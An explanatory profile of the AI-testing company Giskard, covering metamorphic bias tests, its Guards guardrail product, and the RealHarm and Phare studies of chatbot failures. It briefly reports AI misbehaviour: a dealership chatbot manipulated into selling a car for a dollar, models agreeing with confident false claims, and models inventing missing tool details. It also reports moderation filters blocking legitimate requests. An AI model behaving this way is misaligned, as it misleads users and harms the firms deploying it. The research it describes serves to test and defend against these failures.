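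Scholars have used the paper mostly in business research. The economics catalogue IDEAS lists five later works that cite John-Mathews and colleagues, on subjects including marketing with AI, trust in shopping chatbots and how people justify consuming violence. In her talks, Balagué describes three successive phases of AI ethics: broad principles, technical fixes such as fairness metrics, and joint work by computer scientists and social scientists. She uses the 2022 paper as an example of the third. None of these works or talks tests whether a critical space would reveal an injustice that a fairness metric misses. The three researchers had begun to work on that question themselves with the AI Autopsy Platform, an experimental tool for examining AI systems after ethical incidents.

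## What has he done and said at Giskard?

Neither founder mentions the AI Autopsy Platform in his account of how Giskard began. Giskard already existed when the fairness paper announced the platform in 2022, and the company's first tools tested models before release, not after an incident.

### Founders, titles and money

Combessie traces Giskard to a conversation over drinks by the Paris canals, in which he and John-Mathews debated deep learning, software engineering and epistemology. Combessie was by then an engineer at Dataiku, which makes software for data scientists. Both men were disappointed with the tools available to data scientists and wanted "to open up black boxes to the public". John-Mathews gave much the same account two years later in an interview with the website SafetyDetectives, which Pedraza Sedano (2023) republished in *AI Safety and Security* on Giskard's blog.

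There may have been a third founder, Andrey Avtomonov. Data Phoenix, an AI news site, named him alongside the other two in 2023, and his own Product Hunt profile, *Andrey Avtomonov*, gives his title as co-founder and chief technology officer. But the lead investor, Elaia, lists only Combessie and John-Mathews as the entrepreneurs. Giskard's own page, *History, Vision & Values*, also lists only those two, and gives Matteo Dora as chief technology officer. Combessie's 2021 post doesn't mention Avtomonov either. He probably joined early enough to be called a co-founder and later left.

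John-Mathews was chief product officer at the time of the 2023 interview. He still held that post in 2024, when a sponsorship page from Giskard listed Combessie as sole chief executive. He had become co-chief executive by May 2026.

Giskard raised €1.5 million in 2022 from Elaia, Bessemer and individual investors, including the chief technology officer of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In 2023 it won what it describes as a €3 million strategic investment from the European Commission. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists the award under "blended finance", which combines a grant with an investment in the company. The money was for automated testing software to help firms prepare for the EU AI Act. In 2024 Giskard received a €3 million grant from the French public investment bank Bpifrance for research on large language models with a consortium that included the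 French developer Mistral AI.

### How a metamorphic test works

John-Mathews wrote much of Giskard's early teaching material. The company's list of his posts includes a seven-part series on where bias comes from and four tutorials on testing. In the first tutorial, *How to test ML models?*, John-Mathews (2022) explained why ordinary software testing methods don't carry over easily to AI. An AI system can change because its data changed, even if nobody touched the code. Engineers also can't test it piece by piece, since properties such as accuracy emerge only when the data and the learning program are combined. And errors can spread, because one model's output may end up in another's training data.

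The fourth tutorial covers metamorphic tests, which change an input in a known way and check whether the output correctly changes or stays the same. John-Mathews also wrote code for the method, and Combessie copied a version of it as *Textual_metamorphic_testing.py*.

Suppose a bank's model refuses a woman a loan. The test changes "female" to "male" in her application, leaves her income, debts and everything else alone, and runs the model again. If the model now approves the loan, her application counts as changed. The program does the same for every applicant, switching men to women as well, and works out the share of decisions that stayed the same. If 12 decisions changed out of 200, that share is:

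188 / 200 = 0.94

The model passes if the share is above a threshold the user chooses. This model would pass at 0.90 and fail at 0.95. For models that predict a number, such as an interest rate, Giskard's *Metamorphic tests* documentation counts a prediction as changed if it moves by more than 10 per cent. Other tests check whether predictions move in the expected direction. For instance, raising an applicant's income shouldn't lower her chances.

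These tests are easy to run because they don't require knowing which applicants would have repaid. Combessie (2022) announced them that June in *Giskard's new feature* as part of the company's first automated testing tool, along with checks on whether a model works equally well for different groups of customers. The company's example notebook, *German credit scoring*, applies the library to the same German loan data that John-Mathews used in his experiments.

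The choice of threshold can decide the result. In one Giskard scan report, switching gendered words in a set of texts left 397 of 418 predictions unchanged. At a threshold of 95 per cent, the model would have failed by a single prediction.

The score also doesn't show who is harmed. The 12 changed decisions in the loan example might all involve women whom the bank would have accepted as men, or they might involve six women and six men. The first pattern is discrimination and the second looks more like noise, but both score 0.94. A bank that has deleted gender from its data can't compute the score at all, because it has no gender values to switch.

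### From loan models to agents

By September 2023, Giskard's free Python library could test large language models as well as models for tabular data. John-Mathews told SafetyDetectives that the flaws he saw most often included predictions that changed because of a typo, high confidence in wrong answers, and biases by gender, ethnicity or religion. The company made money from a paid platform where teams could share tests and compare models. Data Phoenix described a trial version of LLMon, a tool that monitored language models in use for hallucinations and toxic answers. At first it worked only with OpenAI's models.

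Language models are harder to test than loan models. Two loan decisions are either the same or different, but two differently worded answers may both be right, so someone has to judge them. Agents are even harder to test. They are language models connected to other software, through which they can send messages, change files or make payments.

Giskard moved from testing such systems to intervening in them when it launched Guards in May 2026. A guardrail is a filter that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI system while people are using it. In Tech.eu's *Meet the French startup fixing the guardrail gap holding enterprise AI back* (2026), John-Mathews gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete a budget draft. The wording is inoffensive, so a filter that reads only the text will let the request through. Whether it should be blocked depends on whether the user has permission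 to delete the file. Guards inspects the commands an agent is about to send and can block them, alert the developers or keep a record.

### The case for better guardrails

John-Mathews's public argument has changed less than the product. In an interview on the French channel BFM TV after ChatGPT's release, he discussed bias and industrial accidents and said that tests and safeguards were the way to protect against them, according to Giskard's summary. While he was still chief product officer, the French podcast Mozza Bytes interviewed him about bias, hallucinations, malicious manipulation and private data in companies' use of generative AI. In both interviews he was describing problems that Giskard sells a product to solve. He was also a speaker at Chatbot Summit in 2026, although the event lists no session under his name.

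He told Tech.eu that most older guardrails came from social network moderation and lack context. A bank customer who writes "Fraud claim" may only want to know what to do about a stolen card, but a generic filter may react to the word "fraud". According to the article, such filters block up to 40 per cent of legitimate requests. He also said that agents are open to manipulation because developers train the underlying models to be helpful, which can carry over to malicious requests. For example, one car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a $76,000 vehicle for a dollar.

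The company's best evidence on guardrails is a collection of real failures that four of its researchers published in April 2025. John-Mathews is not among them. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 for which they had all or most of the conversation. They then wrote a corrected version of each, in which the chatbot behaves properly, and ran both sets through ten moderation systems. A good system should flag the 68 originals and none of the corrected versions. They also tried three general-purpose language models as moderators. These are some of the results:

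| System | Real failures caught (of 68) | False alarms (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LlamaGuard with PromptGuard | 29 | 12 |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 | 19 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| LangchainEval | 47 | 8 |
| GPT-4o as moderator | 61 | 5 |

This mostly supports John-Mathews's complaint about the filters available at the time. Nine of the ten missed at least half of the failures or raised false alarms on about half of the corrected versions. The exception was LangchainEval, which uses a proprietary language model as its judge. GPT-4o did better still, but it had the advantage of instructions that listed ten categories of failure the researchers had derived from these same incidents.

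The paper's percentages are less reliable than its counts. Its "false positive rate" is the number of false alarms divided by all alarms, which for LLM Guard is 35 out of 87, or 40 per cent. The usual calculation divides by the number of safe conversations, which gives 35 out of 68, or 51 per cent. The same correction lowers Mistral's rate from 40 to 28 per cent. Tech.eu gives no source for its figure of 40 per cent. If it came from this table, it would measure the share of alarms that were false, not the share of legitimate requests that the filters blocked.

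Misinformation was the most common type of failure, accounting for over a third of incidents. Le Jeune and colleagues attribute 76 per cent of incidents to flaws in the model and only 15 per cent to deliberate abuse, so a firm that worries only about attackers neglects the larger problem. They also report that 87 per cent of the harm was to reputation, but that figure mostly reflects how they chose the cases. They counted only harm to the company running the chatbot, not to society, and could include only public incidents. They warn against treating such a small collection as a quantitative benchmark.

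Running Guards on the same 136 conversations would be easy, but Tech.eu reports no results from this or any other test of the product. The case for Guards therefore depends on the weakness of most of its older competitors.

### Hallucination and Phare

John-Mathews told Tech.eu that a wrong answer about a washing machine's voltage "could be a disaster". The article also describes a subtler danger, that a chatbot may agree with a user who is already sceptical of antibiotics or vaccines.

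Giskard's researchers had measured this tendency a year earlier in *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux et al., 2025), which tested 17 language models in English, French and Spanish. This paper also has four authors from the company (Le Jeune, Malézieux, Weixuan Xiao and Matteo Dora), and John-Mathews is again not one of them. Neither paper cites his research.

In one test, they presented the models with false claims about topics such as conspiracy theories and alternative medicine, and varied how sure the user sounded by opening with phrases such as "Could it be true that" or "I firmly believe that". Ten of the 17 models were significantly worse at rejecting the claim when the user sounded confident, with accuracy falling by up to 15 per cent. In another test, they asked questions based on satirical news stories. Telling the models to answer briefly made 11 of the 17 significantly worse at resisting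 the false premise, by up to 20 per cent. The researchers suggest that a short answer leaves no room to explain what is wrong with the question. The finding is useful because companies often ask for short answers to save money.

In a third test, which is relevant to agents, the researchers asked models to use a piece of software, such as a restaurant search, and sometimes left out information it needed. Leaving out information reduced accuracy more than any other change they tried, because the models tended to make up the missing detail when they should have held off.

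To test for bias, Le Jeune and colleagues had each model write many short stories about characters such as an engineer going to a job interview, and recorded which traits appeared together. All the models produced debatable associations, for example between gender and profession. The researchers then described these patterns to the same model and asked whether they were harmful stereotypes. Often the answer was yes, so a model can call a stereotype harmful and still write it into its stories. The score they built on this, "self-coherency", is a poor guide to fairness, because a model that produced a sexist pattern and then defended it would score perfectly.

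The models did better when users wanted approval for something dangerous, such as an extreme diet. They gave safe answers between 70 and nearly 100 per cent of the time.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked most of the answers by majority vote. All three were also among the 17 models tested, so each had one of the three votes on its own answers. The researchers compared samples of the marking with human judgements, but they accept that measuring the judges' influence needs further work. They also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers have since replaced most of the tested models, so the scores are more out of date than the methods.

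### Regulation and independence

European law has been part of Giskard's sales pitch from the start. John-Mathews opened his first testing tutorial, in March 2022, with the article of the draft AI Act that required quality management systems, and concluded that the ability to create tests was becoming crucial.

By 2026 he was proposing "policy-as-code", in which Giskard would turn a company's or regulator's rules into instructions that software enforces automatically. He told Tech.eu that compliance teams still worked with Word documents, spreadsheets and annual audits while developers updated their agents every week. "We want to turn European AI governance into actual products and enforceable systems," he said. Software can enforce a rule about who may delete a file more easily than a rule against discrimination, because somebody must first decide how to measure discrimination and how large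 a gap to accept.

In 2023 he also advised organisations to have third-party experts audit their security, and on its sponsorship page Giskard calls for evaluators separate from the developers of AI models. This is sensible advice, but outside evaluation is also Giskard's business, and the company is not entirely separate from the developers it evaluates. Google DeepMind helped fund Phare, along with Bpifrance and the EU. Mistral AI is a partner in the Bpifrance project, and Giskard lists a Mistral co-founder, Charles Gorintin, among its investors. By 2026 both Mistral and Google DeepMind were using Giskard's testing platform.

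Giskard's tools are hard to judge from outside coverage. Data Phoenix predicted that Giskard would become one of the top companies in its field, and Tech.eu repeated Giskard's description of Guards as Europe's first independent sovereign guardrail platform for agents. Neither article describes a hands-on test of the software.

Phare's results, at least, show no obvious favouritism towards its funders. Both Mistral models tested and two of the three Google models were among the ten that did significantly worse when the user sounded confident. None of the three models from Anthropic was among them, and Anthropic doesn't appear among Phare's funders. Giskard has also published the code and some of the questions, so a sceptical competitor could rerun the tests.
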